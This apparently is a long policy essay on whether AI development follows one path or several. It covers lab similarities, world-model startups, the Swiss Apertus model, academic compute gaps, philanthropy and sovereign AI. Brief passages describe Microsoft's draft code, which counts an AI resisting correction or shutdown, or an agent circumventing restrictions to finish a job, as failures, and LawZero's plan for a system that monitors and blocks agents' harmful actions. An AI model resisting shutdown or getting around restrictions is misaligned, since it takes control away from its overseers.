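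Even one person can matter a great deal. In 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. He had no influence over whether nuclear weapons would exist, but he may have helped prevent their use.

AI policy falls between these scales. Governments usually want to know what will happen over the next five or twenty years, and over that period neither the long trend nor any individual decision is a safe guide on its own.

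The pressure to compete also varies. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, makes a similar point using the metaphor of the stream, noting that much of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers far above the sea. The Amish still live without much modern technology, although a feudal neighbour would have conquered them. Pressure would fall further if rivals could make agreements and check that everyone kept them. Today's poor coordination may improve, although determinists tend to treat it as permanent. However, trust and institutions usually take much longer to build than a new AI model.

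### Arrival, form and control

People in this debate often conflate three claims, though each could be true without the others. The first is that people will create a certain capability, such as AI that can do any job. The second is that they will all create it in much the same way. The third is that one kind of institution, such as a large company, will end up controlling it.

The evidence for determinism is strongest on whether a technology will arrive at all. When the ingredients are available and the rewards are large, many people have a reason to try to build it, and stopping all of them is hard. It is therefore unwise to plan as if nobody will ever build highly capable AI, though this evidence is little help in predicting when someone will.

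The evidence is mixed on whether a technology's form is fixed in advance. Hall and Héroult independently found the same chemical process, but early societies wrote on different materials, including clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark, as Barnett and colleagues themselves note. Light-water reactors became dominant partly because the US Navy chose them early. The same basic invention can also have different effects in different places. China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much harder to use there than in Europe.

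The Mechanize examples prove very little about who will control a technology, and some of them suggest that control can be divided. If two inventors can build a jet engine independently, two rival countries can each have one. Knowing that a technology will arrive is also not enough to predict who will control it. Nuclear weapons and strong encryption both spread despite efforts to restrict them, but only governments have nuclear weapons, while almost anyone with a phone can use encryption.

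A determinist could reply that competition selects institutions as well as technologies. If companies consistently build better AI than universities and governments do, those institutions may lose their researchers, users and money, much as local power stations gave way to the grid. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how soon falling behind does harm. Tokugawa Japan lasted for two centuries because the harm came late, and a government can also delay it by funding its own AI.

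Competitive coexistence depends mostly on who controls the AI. Developers with different owners and rules could offer real alternatives, as rival aircraft manufacturers do, even if their models were nearly identical. The form of the technology matters more to people such as Drago, who want a different kind of AI, because AI that assists workers cannot become a real alternative if every developer has to build AI that replaces them.

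Safe coexistence depends more on the route and speed of AI development than on the destination. *Water Above the Ocean* compares how former British colonies became independent. Independence was coming for all of them, but Canada's was slow and orderly, while India's came with the displacement of millions of people and hundreds of thousands of deaths. Similarly, a developer who is sure that powerful AI will arrive anyway still affects how much time everyone else has to prepare.

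## Are the leading companies on one path or several?

Companies now build most of the world's notable AI models, and the best-known ones have different owners and compete hard for customers. But they use the same basic design, buy many of the same chips and hire one another's staff, so a customer who switches companies may still get the same kind of AI.

### Working backwards from ChatGPT

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) examines how five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft) reached their present position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

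Fletcher and Khan used critical pathway analysis, which traces a successful product back to the events that had to happen first. ChatGPT, for instance, depended on the transformer design that Google published in 2017 and on the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. They then judged how much each event had influenced later ones, and looked for decisions that could have gone another way. They also mapped the jobs, collaborations and investments that connect about 60 leading people with about 40 organisations.

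They concluded that today's AI came to dominate through a few business decisions that reinforced one another, rather than through a neutral search for the best technology. Developers scaled up transformers, sold access to their models instead of giving them away, presented them as chat assistants, and partnered with the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power.

### What the companies share

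The transformer is the most basic thing they have in common. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama all descend from the 2017 design.

The rest of the method spread as people moved between firms. Many of OpenAI's early researchers came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior staff left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic. One of them, Jared Kaplan, had worked on scaling laws, which describe how predictably a model improves with more data and compute. Both companies planned around these laws, so their technical approaches remained much the same despite the disagreement over safety.

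Several people who had refined OpenAI's GPT-4o left to start Thinking Machines Lab, and three of them returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. The French company Mistral is a partial exception, because its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Fletcher and Khan are unsure whether it offers a different approach or a thriftier version of the same one.

This map of careers is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the AI industry is unusually close-knit. Fletcher and Khan picked people with leading roles at these companies, so the network was likely to look close-knit, and they do not compare it with one from another industry.

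The companies' investors overlap too. Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024, and Google has also invested in it. Microsoft put a further $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023. These deals give the developer money and compute, and the cloud company a large customer. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) warns that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. The paper is a review of existing research and does not measure how common this is. Shared dependence is a risk because if a cloud provider raises its prices, every model that runs there becomes more expensive.

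Nvidia supplies chips to many of these developers and invests in some of them. DeepLearning.AI's *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) describes Nvidia as central to AI worldwide in both roles. Fletcher and Khan argue that developers can realistically explore only the designs that Nvidia's products run well. But they go too far in calling it a sole supplier, because Google trains Gemini on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Google.

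AI developers can also stop sharing a supplier. Scale AI used to provide training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 Meta, a competitor of all three, bought a stake in Scale AI and hired its co-founder, and the three developers began to cut ties with the company.

Finally, the companies compare themselves on the same benchmarks, or standard tests. Fletcher and Khan hypothesize, plausibly, that this discourages anyone from trying a design that would do worse at first, even if it might do better later.

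### Why some alternatives lasted

Fletcher and Khan compare three lines of AI development. Developers of closed models, which keep their weights private, have concentrated on raising capital, buying compute and controlling how customers reach their products, and have largely regulated themselves. Open-weight models let many more people experiment, but they also spread the risks to places where no stable institution is responsible for them. The third line covers models for a single field and sovereign AI, which a state can run and control without permission from foreign firms or governments. Fletcher and Khan think this line's narrower scope may make it easier to hold to account.

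The five detailed histories behind this comparison are all about American companies, and most of these companies' main products are closed. The conclusions about open-weight and sovereign AI are based on much less evidence.

Fletcher and Khan also looked at why some alternatives did better than others. Those that succeeded fitted a commercial opportunity. Anthropic's emphasis on safety survived partly because the company could also sell its models, though this left it dependent on its cloud investors. Projects stalled when they needed years of protection before they could show results. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than today's, and gave it four years. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and one of its leaders complained publicly that safety had not kept pace with products. Other alternatives failed or were absorbed by larger companies because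 competitors could copy whatever made them distinctive.

This account is believable but hard to disprove, because almost any project that survives in a commercial industry will look afterwards as if it fitted a commercial opportunity.

### How much the study can prove

Fletcher and Khan say that the abandoned alternatives "were not impossible paths". Their best evidence is LaMDA, a chatbot that Google had working in 2021 but held back because it was worried about safety and its reputation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about 18 months later, and it reached 100 million users within two months. Google clearly could have released a chatbot sooner, because it already had one.

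It is much harder to say what would have happened next. Fletcher and Khan suggest that if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, Anthropic would probably not exist. By their own account, though, Anthropic's founders had set it up by that February. Google's release would have come too late to prevent that, although it might have caused Anthropic to fail.

More generally, working backwards from successful products can show what the winners needed, but not whether the losers would have succeeded with the same help. Fletcher and Khan regret, for example, that nobody formed an open research consortium around GPT-3. To judge its chances, they would have needed to follow some open projects as closely as they followed the five companies. They mention EleutherAI, which tried to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, but do not trace its history in the same way. They also relied on judgement to weight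 events, and another team might weight them differently.

A qualitative study like this can show that managers had real options and chose between them for reasons that were not purely technical, but not that their companies would have survived competition if they had chosen differently. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights, another company might have kept its next model private and used the income to pull ahead. Better evidence comes from cases where companies faced the same choice, made different decisions and stayed in business.

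### Open and closed release

Leading companies have differed on whether to release their models' weights. In 2020 OpenAI let customers send requests to GPT-3 over the internet but kept the weights private. It explained that this let it respond to misuse, whereas it could not tighten access to weights that people had already downloaded. It could also charge for each use and learn how customers used the model. Meta later released the weights of its Llama models, and both companies went on building AI. Keeping the weights private was therefore a choice, at least for a company like Meta that earns its money from advertising.

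Companies often decide whether to release weights one model at a time, rather than as part of a company-wide direction. Google sells access to Gemini but gives away the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Fletcher and Khan regard the Gemma releases as a defensive response to Llama. xAI released Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed almost any use, but published no guidelines for users and no account of how the model might fail.

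Open-weight models are the best-proven alternative to the closed products. People already use them for real work, and the best are only some months behind the frontier. Their funding is less secure because publishers get little direct income from the people who download them. If a publisher loses interest, someone else has to pay for the next model.

### AMI Labs and world models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, offers a more radical alternative. He left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching the world.

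AMI Labs is developing world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action will have. Singapore's investment promotion agency, EDB, says these models learn mainly from visual material. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several ways of lifting a box and choose the one most likely to work.

LeCun's preferred method is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. A system could learn from video in a similar way by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but it would waste computation on details such as the movement of leaves in the wind. JEPA instead turns each part of the video into a compressed description and learns to predict the next description. The main difficulty is that the system can end up giving everything the same description, which makes prediction easy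 but useless, so researchers must train it in ways that prevent this.

The company is well funded for its age. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The amount raised is about as much as Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, but about an eighth of what Amazon committed to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Investors included Samsung and Nvidia, so even LeCun, the best-known critic of language models, has taken money from the main supplier of chips for them.

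AMI Labs has much less to show for its technology so far. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the approach in theory but found that current models are brittle. Futurum Group's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* says that LeCun planned to spend the first year on research and expected products to take years. In September 2026 a company vice-president still described it as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI Labs is surviving for now, but it does not yet offer a product that anyone could choose over a language model.

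World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, makes Marble, a system that generates three-dimensional scenes people can explore. It released a newer model, Atlas, to developers in November 2026. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it had agreed to sell itself to the chip maker AMD, which should complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approve. World Labs wanted to grow faster and work more closely with the makers of its hardware, and it promises widely accessible open models. AMD may be able to sustain the work for longer than a young company could, but after the purchase it will decide how much to spend on it.

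### Designs without the transformer

A world model can be built with a transformer. The JEPA systems that LeCun's team built at Meta used transformers to process images and video. They differed from language models far more in what they learned to predict than in the kind of network they used.

Liquid AI, a company founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has moved further from the standard design. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with the other words in a text and requires a lot of computation when the text is long. Liquid AI raised $250 million in 2024, in a round led by AMD, and in 2025 it released small language models that replace most attention layers with a less demanding operation that uses only neighbouring words. These models can run on a phone or laptop. They show that a mostly different design can be useful on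 small devices, but they do not compete with frontier models.

### Microsoft's code of conduct

Microsoft proposes to change the rules for its AI, not the underlying technology. For years it relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that a revised agreement now lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls his aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays on humanity's side.

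In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code that ranks human control above capability. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the company's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. An AI agent that got around a restriction to finish a job would have failed, even if it did the job well.

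Money is unlikely to be the obstacle for Microsoft, which already has its own models for reasoning, coding, images and speech. But *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) says the company's 37-page draft code of conduct is meant to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to know whether it will change how models behave. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) adds that the code covers Microsoft's own models but not those it hosts for other companies, so a business that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud would get no protection from it.

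A written code is not new either. In 2022 Anthropic published a method that trains a model to criticise and revise its answers according to a list of principles. Microsoft is using a similar tool on a similar kind of model, though its priorities may be stricter.

### Variants or separate paths?

A path depends on who leads the work, what they build, whom they build it for, and under what rules. Each of the leading companies has its own management, even if some share investors. But they build mostly similar systems, since all of them are making larger and better-trained transformers and judging them by similar benchmarks. This is close to what Dosi meant by a single technological trajectory.

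The third test gives a mixed result. The companies sell general-purpose assistants to many of the same people and businesses, but their rules differ. In 2023 Anthropic committed to specific safety measures for models that reach certain levels of danger. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one a month later. Such differences could matter a great deal for safe coexistence. But a company can drop a voluntary rule much more easily than it can change its technology, so differences in rules are a weak basis for calling its work a separate path.

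The leading companies are best seen as variants of one path. Open release lets more people use and adapt a model, but it creates a new path only if someone else takes over directing the work. Microsoft's code might create a new path if it shaped training long enough to make the company's models a different kind of product.

AMI Labs currently comes closest to a separate path because it has its own leadership and a different technical goal. But its people still have ties to the mainstream companies. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that LeCun and Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini, have joined the same investment fund. Google DeepMind also builds world models, and *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) describes a new company started by people who worked on them. If LeCun's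 method succeeds, the leading companies could add it to their language models, and his path might merge with theirs.

Having several suppliers on one path is still useful. If one company raises its prices or withdraws a model, a hospital can switch to another. Switching helps much less with a weakness that all the models share, such as a tendency to make up facts. To avoid that weakness, the hospital would need AI that works differently.

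## Can universities and philanthropies still pursue AI of their own?

Universities and charitable foundations do not have to sell what they make, so they can build AI that few companies would pay for, such as a model that translates into a language with about 60,000 speakers, or one whose training data anyone can inspect. Their main difficulty is getting enough compute.

### The compute gap

Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it grows roughly 4,000-fold in five years. Median research spending at American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose by about 50 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and cheaper chips make up only part of the difference.

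Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, which found none from universities. In a survey the same year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the graphics chips that do most AI training) at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey covered only about 50 people, so its figures could easily be off.

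A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It collected papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors, most of them at universities. The median paper used four GPUs. The true number may be higher, because only about one paper in six gave a figure. Among authors whose papers could be compared with their own accounts, 46 per cent had used more GPUs than they published.

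Four GPUs are enough for many experiments but far too few to train a large model from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, trained its Olmo 3 model on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in 56 days. The model has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training it on four H100s would have taken about 40 years.

Academics nevertheless write most of the research. About three-quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected had a senior author at a university. But only 13 per cent dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of general data. Most of the others studied how to adapt or run a finished model, and they used Meta's Llama more than any other model. Much academic AI research therefore depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights.

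The US government has tried to narrow the gap with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing that their own institutions cannot afford. A pilot began in January 2024, and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of its resources. According to Allen and Taufer, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

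That is about a thirtieth of what AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised in its first funding round. The comparison is rough, since the award is for setting up an organisation and partners can supply computers separately. Still, a programme that divides its resources among hundreds of teams will help many people run experiments but probably won't give any of them enough to train a frontier model.

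Resources are also uneven among universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. In the most recent year of spending data, research budgets grew sharply at the best-funded computing departments but barely changed at those near the bottom. If universities build large models of their own, only a few are likely to do so.

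### Apertus

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in building a large model at its universities. Its two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours.

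In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) call the model fully open, meaning that they publish its weights, training data, code, recipes (the settings and order of each training stage) and values (a written charter for how the model should behave). An open-weight model such as Llama comes with only the weights in full. The extra material lets researchers check, for example, whether test questions were in the training data, or trace an odd claim by the model back to the text that may have caused it.

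The team also trained only on sources with permissive licences and removed personal information. It excluded websites whose owners had opted out of automated collection, including copies made before they opted out.

An outside laboratory has checked part of this. AIAL, in Dublin, grades developers' public summaries of their training data, and it gave the first summary 92.9 per cent for transparency. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) is more critical of the next summary, scoring it below 48 per cent for the clarity of its general information.

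Version 1.5 came out in July 2026. The team built it by training the existing models further, and added the ability to interpret images and sound, an optional mode in which the model reasons before it answers, and support for documents four times as long.

The newer version of Apertus is a clear improvement on version 1.0 but remains well behind the best open-weight models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger Apertus model got 64 per cent right, compared with 96 per cent for Google's Gemma 4, which has fewer than half as many parameters. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, Apertus got 32 per cent and Gemma got 72 per cent, while random guessing would get 25 per cent. Apertus's reasoning mode raised its mathematics score to 74 per cent but did not improve its science score.

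Xu and colleagues leave the leading closed models out of these comparisons, so the gap to the frontier is harder to measure. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models at its release. This is one person's estimate, but he has no obvious reason to criticize a model his company sells services for.

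Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) describes a test of a chatbot that the Zurich digital agency runs to answer questions about the city from official documents. In August 2026, Liip put 20 questions to one version running on Apertus 1.5 and another running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in the family that OpenAI had released the month before. On a scale from 1 to 6, Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15, and they tied on 12 questions. The gap was wider in ordinary use by the public, where Liip's automatic scoring rated 59 per cent of Apertus's answers as good, against 87 per cent of Luna's.

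Some of this gap comes from the setup around the models. The Apertus version scored 6 when asked in German how old Zurich is but 2 when asked in English, probably because its search software struggled to match English questions to German documents. Liip also gave Apertus half as much source text to work from, because each unit of text cost about four times as much to process as with Luna. A public model can therefore come close to a cheap commercial one at a routine task but cost more to use.

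### What Apertus is good for

The strongest evidence for Apertus comes from Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual readers to rate translations from German into Sursilvan, one of its written forms, without telling them which model had produced each translation. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model averaged 77 out of 100. EuroLLM, a European model nearly three times its size, averaged 3.5, and a small model from Mistral got 0. The readers came from the project team and its professional contacts, but any resulting bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The team had trained Apertus specifically for this, which a company has little commercial reason to do.

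Apertus has found users too. The canton of Ticino runs it to translate government documents that it does not want to send to a commercial provider, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament. AI Singapore adapted it for South-East Asian languages, partly because it could see exactly what had gone into the training. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads, though some people may have downloaded it only out of curiosity. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments, which is a more useful number. Liip itself had not used Apertus in any work for clients.

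Apertus's developers do not claim more than this. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

Publishing a model is also much cheaper than running it for everybody who wants to use it. Public AI, a nonprofit, runs Apertus and other public models and offers them through a website and a service for programmers. Its partners include public supercomputing centres in Germany and Australia, as well as Intel and Amazon's cloud business. Apertus relies on companies in other ways too. Its chips come from Nvidia, and the team used worked solutions written by stronger models to train it to reason, which is a form of distillation.

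A commercial developer also learns from millions of conversations with its customers, and a university has nothing comparable. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, has agreed to help fill this gap by passing on feedback that users of its AI assistant choose to share.

How long Apertus can continue depends on public computing time. It already uses a large share of what Switzerland has, and its community lead told Ibrahim that the allocation is open to debate. In *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), Public AI promised Apertus 2 in "months, not years", and the official plan is for 2027.

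### Does openness hold these models back?

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that being truly open means giving up some data, which hurts performance. This is plausible, since a developer that publishes its training data can't easily include material it has no right to share. But the gap between Apertus and other fully open models suggests that openness is only part of the explanation.

The Allen Institute also publishes its data, code and training recipes. Its Olmo 3.1 model has less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model, but it scored 80 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 64 for Apertus. When both models reasoned before answering, Olmo scored 79 per cent and Apertus 22 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with harder problems. K2-V2, a fully open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, did better than both on general knowledge.

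Apertus has stricter rules about data than most, and it spreads its training over more than 1,000 languages, which may make it somewhat weaker in English and mathematics. But much of the difference probably comes from how much effort each team put into teaching its model to reason. A university can improve that training without becoming less open. Even Olmo, though, scored 35 per cent on the science questions, far behind Gemma.

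The Allen Institute is the best current example of a philanthropic laboratory that builds large models. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014, and his money allowed it to hire engineers and buy computing on a scale that few university departments can match. It has also needed other funders. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models for science, about half of it from Nvidia.

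### Data centres on campus

Many universities want control over the AI their students use but don't want to train a model. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges are asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar, and California State University has begun talking to both about working together. UC San Diego already runs its own assistant, TritonGPT, on university machines.

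Cost and data security are two reasons for universities to build their own AI systems. *Why are California universities building data centers?* (Whalen, 2026) reports that in-house systems can be cheaper for a university than paying for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The community colleges say theirs would come at a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions". They have more than two million students, so $21 million would be about $10 per student, far less than an ordinary subscription.

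However, that claim comes from a funding request, and nobody has yet tested it at that size. Liip's experience with Apertus suggests the opposite, although Liip was paying an outside host for each piece of text. A data centre costs nearly as much idle as busy, so a university saves money only if enough people use it. If students prefer ChatGPT, the university could end up paying for both. This may happen at the University of California, which announced another deal to give students ChatGPT in the same month that it was discussing an alternative.

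A university that runs Llama in its own data centre decides who can use it and what happens to the records, but it still depends on a model that Meta built. It would come closer to a separate path of AI development if it ran Apertus or Olmo and sent improvements back to their developers.

### How a little money kept neural networks alive

Philanthropies have much less to spend than the leading companies, but a small grant has sometimes made a big difference. The usual example is Canada's support for research on neural networks when most computer scientists had lost interest in them.

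The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by government grants and private donations, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it began a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, whose members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme's budget of a few hundred thousand dollars a year paid mainly for researchers to meet, compare results and train students. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a method for training networks with many layers, which persuaded more people to try such networks.

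Money on this scale was enough because the experiments were cheap. AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012, took less than a week to train on two GPUs made for video games. An academic with four GPUs today has much better equipment than AlexNet's makers did. But the gap between that equipment and what the leading companies use has grown, and it has become harder to show that a new idea works without testing it on a large model.

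It is easy to draw too much from the Canadian case, because funders have also supported plenty of unfashionable ideas that stayed unfashionable for good reason, and those are rarely written about. The case does suggest that paying just enough to keep a line of research alive makes most sense when the research is cheap and the funder can wait. CIFAR did not end up controlling the results, though, since Google soon hired AlexNet's makers.

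### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received about $130 million in donations. That was a lot by academic standards, yet by 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions for compute, and no donor was offering that much.

OpenAI's nonprofit created a company that could take money from investors. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This let OpenAI accept Microsoft's first $1 billion while the nonprofit kept legal authority over the company.

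In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used that authority to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to replace the company's leader but could not do so and keep the company together. By then OpenAI depended on employees who held valuable shares and on Microsoft, which supplied its computers.

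In October 2025 OpenAI simplified its structure and dropped the limit on returns. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards started with almost the same members, so it is hard to see how the Foundation would act as an independent check.

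The charity behind OpenAI had turned donations of about $130 million into a stake worth about $130 billion, but its attempt to develop AI outside the commercial world failed. The failure fits Sutton's account of sunk costs. A donor could afford to enter the field in 2015, but staying at the frontier meant matching companies that could reinvest their revenue, and OpenAI could do that only by becoming such a company itself.

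A donor who wants to avoid this has to either choose work that will not need ever more compute or accept being some way behind the frontier. The Allen Institute has accepted being behind.

### What donors pay for now

Several large philanthropic programmes have started since 2025, but little of their combined budgets goes into building AI.

LawZero does intend to build AI. Bengio founded it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He wants to create what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to check an AI agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. LawZero counts as a separate path because its technical aim differs from that of the leading companies, and it has its own leadership and no product to sell. But its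 starting budget was less than 3 per cent of AMI Labs' first funding round, and a system much less capable than the agent it checks may not recognise a clever plan as dangerous. LawZero may find, as OpenAI did, that its idea needs more compute than donors will pay for.

The French government and a group of foundations and companies launched the Current AI initiative in Paris in February 2025, with $400 million in commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It aims to support AI in the public interest, mainly through better datasets, open software and ways of holding developers to account. Such work can make public models cheaper to build, and a good dataset in a neglected language might help Apertus more than another month of training on the Alps supercomputer. However, most of the work does not involve building models, and the donors include Google.

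Humanity AI instead funds people and organisations working on how AI affects democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. Ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The money may well change what the public demands of AI companies or what laws those companies have to follow, but it will not give anybody a different model to use.

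The OpenAI Foundation is by far the richest of these bodies. When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and making society more resilient to the risks of AI. Much of this money would pay for applying AI or protecting people from it. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the value of OpenAI, which makes it an unlikely sponsor of a serious competitor.

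Foundations also pay for only a small part of academic research on large models. Among the papers whose funding Hao and colleagues could identify, about 10 per cent acknowledged a foundation, 29 per cent a company and 85 per cent a government. Only about one paper in six or seven gave this information, so the proportions are approximate. If foundations withdrew, AI research would continue, though some work that neither governments nor companies want to fund might stop.

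### Weakness or specialisation?

Scientists who use AI in their research mostly choose small models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined references to AI models in about half a million papers, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models scientists used had fewer than a billion parameters. The average new model that year was 6.9 times larger than the average model scientists used, whereas in 2015 scientists used models larger than most of those being built.

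Trišović and colleagues see this as a sign that science is missing out. Papers that used larger models appeared in more prestigious journals and collected somewhat more citations. But a wealthy laboratory can afford bigger models and would probably publish in better journals anyway. Scientists also mostly used vision models, and a small one is the right tool for a biologist who needs to count cells in a photograph and has no use for a general-purpose system.

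Small scale is a disadvantage on tasks that reward general ability. Apertus trails other open models on multi-step tasks, according to Artificialy, and extra knowledge of Swiss languages will not fix that. Local knowledge may not be a safe speciality either. On a test of questions about Switzerland, the larger Apertus model scored 70 per cent and Gemma 78, even though Google did not build Gemma for the Swiss. As general models improve, they may outperform smaller developers' models in many of the subjects those developers hoped to specialise in. Romansh has been an exception so far because there is so little of it online for a general model to learn from.

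Openness is a more durable advantage. Google could make Gemma much better without letting researchers inspect its training data. Anyone who needs to inspect that kind of data has to use Apertus, Olmo or a similarly open model, and these models need only be good enough for the job. By that standard, a few university and nonprofit laboratories have achieved competitive coexistence in translation, some public services and research on how models learn, but not in the most demanding uses, and nothing in their budgets suggests that this will soon change.

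The case for philanthropies building their own models is weaker. Apart from the Allen Institute, philanthropic model-building projects are still barely surviving. Philanthropies have a better chance of contributing to safe coexistence by funding work on risks that companies neglect, which does not require owning a leading model. For now, universities and nonprofits add little danger. Nobody can recall the weights they publish, but anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download a more capable one from a company.

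Many academics also build on models that those companies release for download. Trišović and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open, but that the use of closed models was growing much faster. If companies stopped publishing new weights, researchers could keep their old copies of Llama and Gemma, but those would fall further behind each year. Apertus and Olmo would then be among the few modern models outsiders could still study, and their funders would have to decide whether to pay for much larger ones.

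## Can states build AI that does not depend on the leading companies?

Governments have far more money than universities or foundations. They can also change laws, get power stations built faster and tell their own offices which software to use. Many now want sovereign AI, so that no foreign company or government can switch off something their hospitals or tax offices rely on. This worry became more concrete in June 2026, when a US government order cut off access to Anthropic's leading model for customers abroad.

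A state's independence in AI is usually a matter of degree. The layers of AI are chips, the data centres that hold them, data and models, and the applications people use. A state can own one of these layers and rent the others.

### Four approaches

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compare how nine governments have built or bought these layers. They describe four approaches, which many countries mix: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options.

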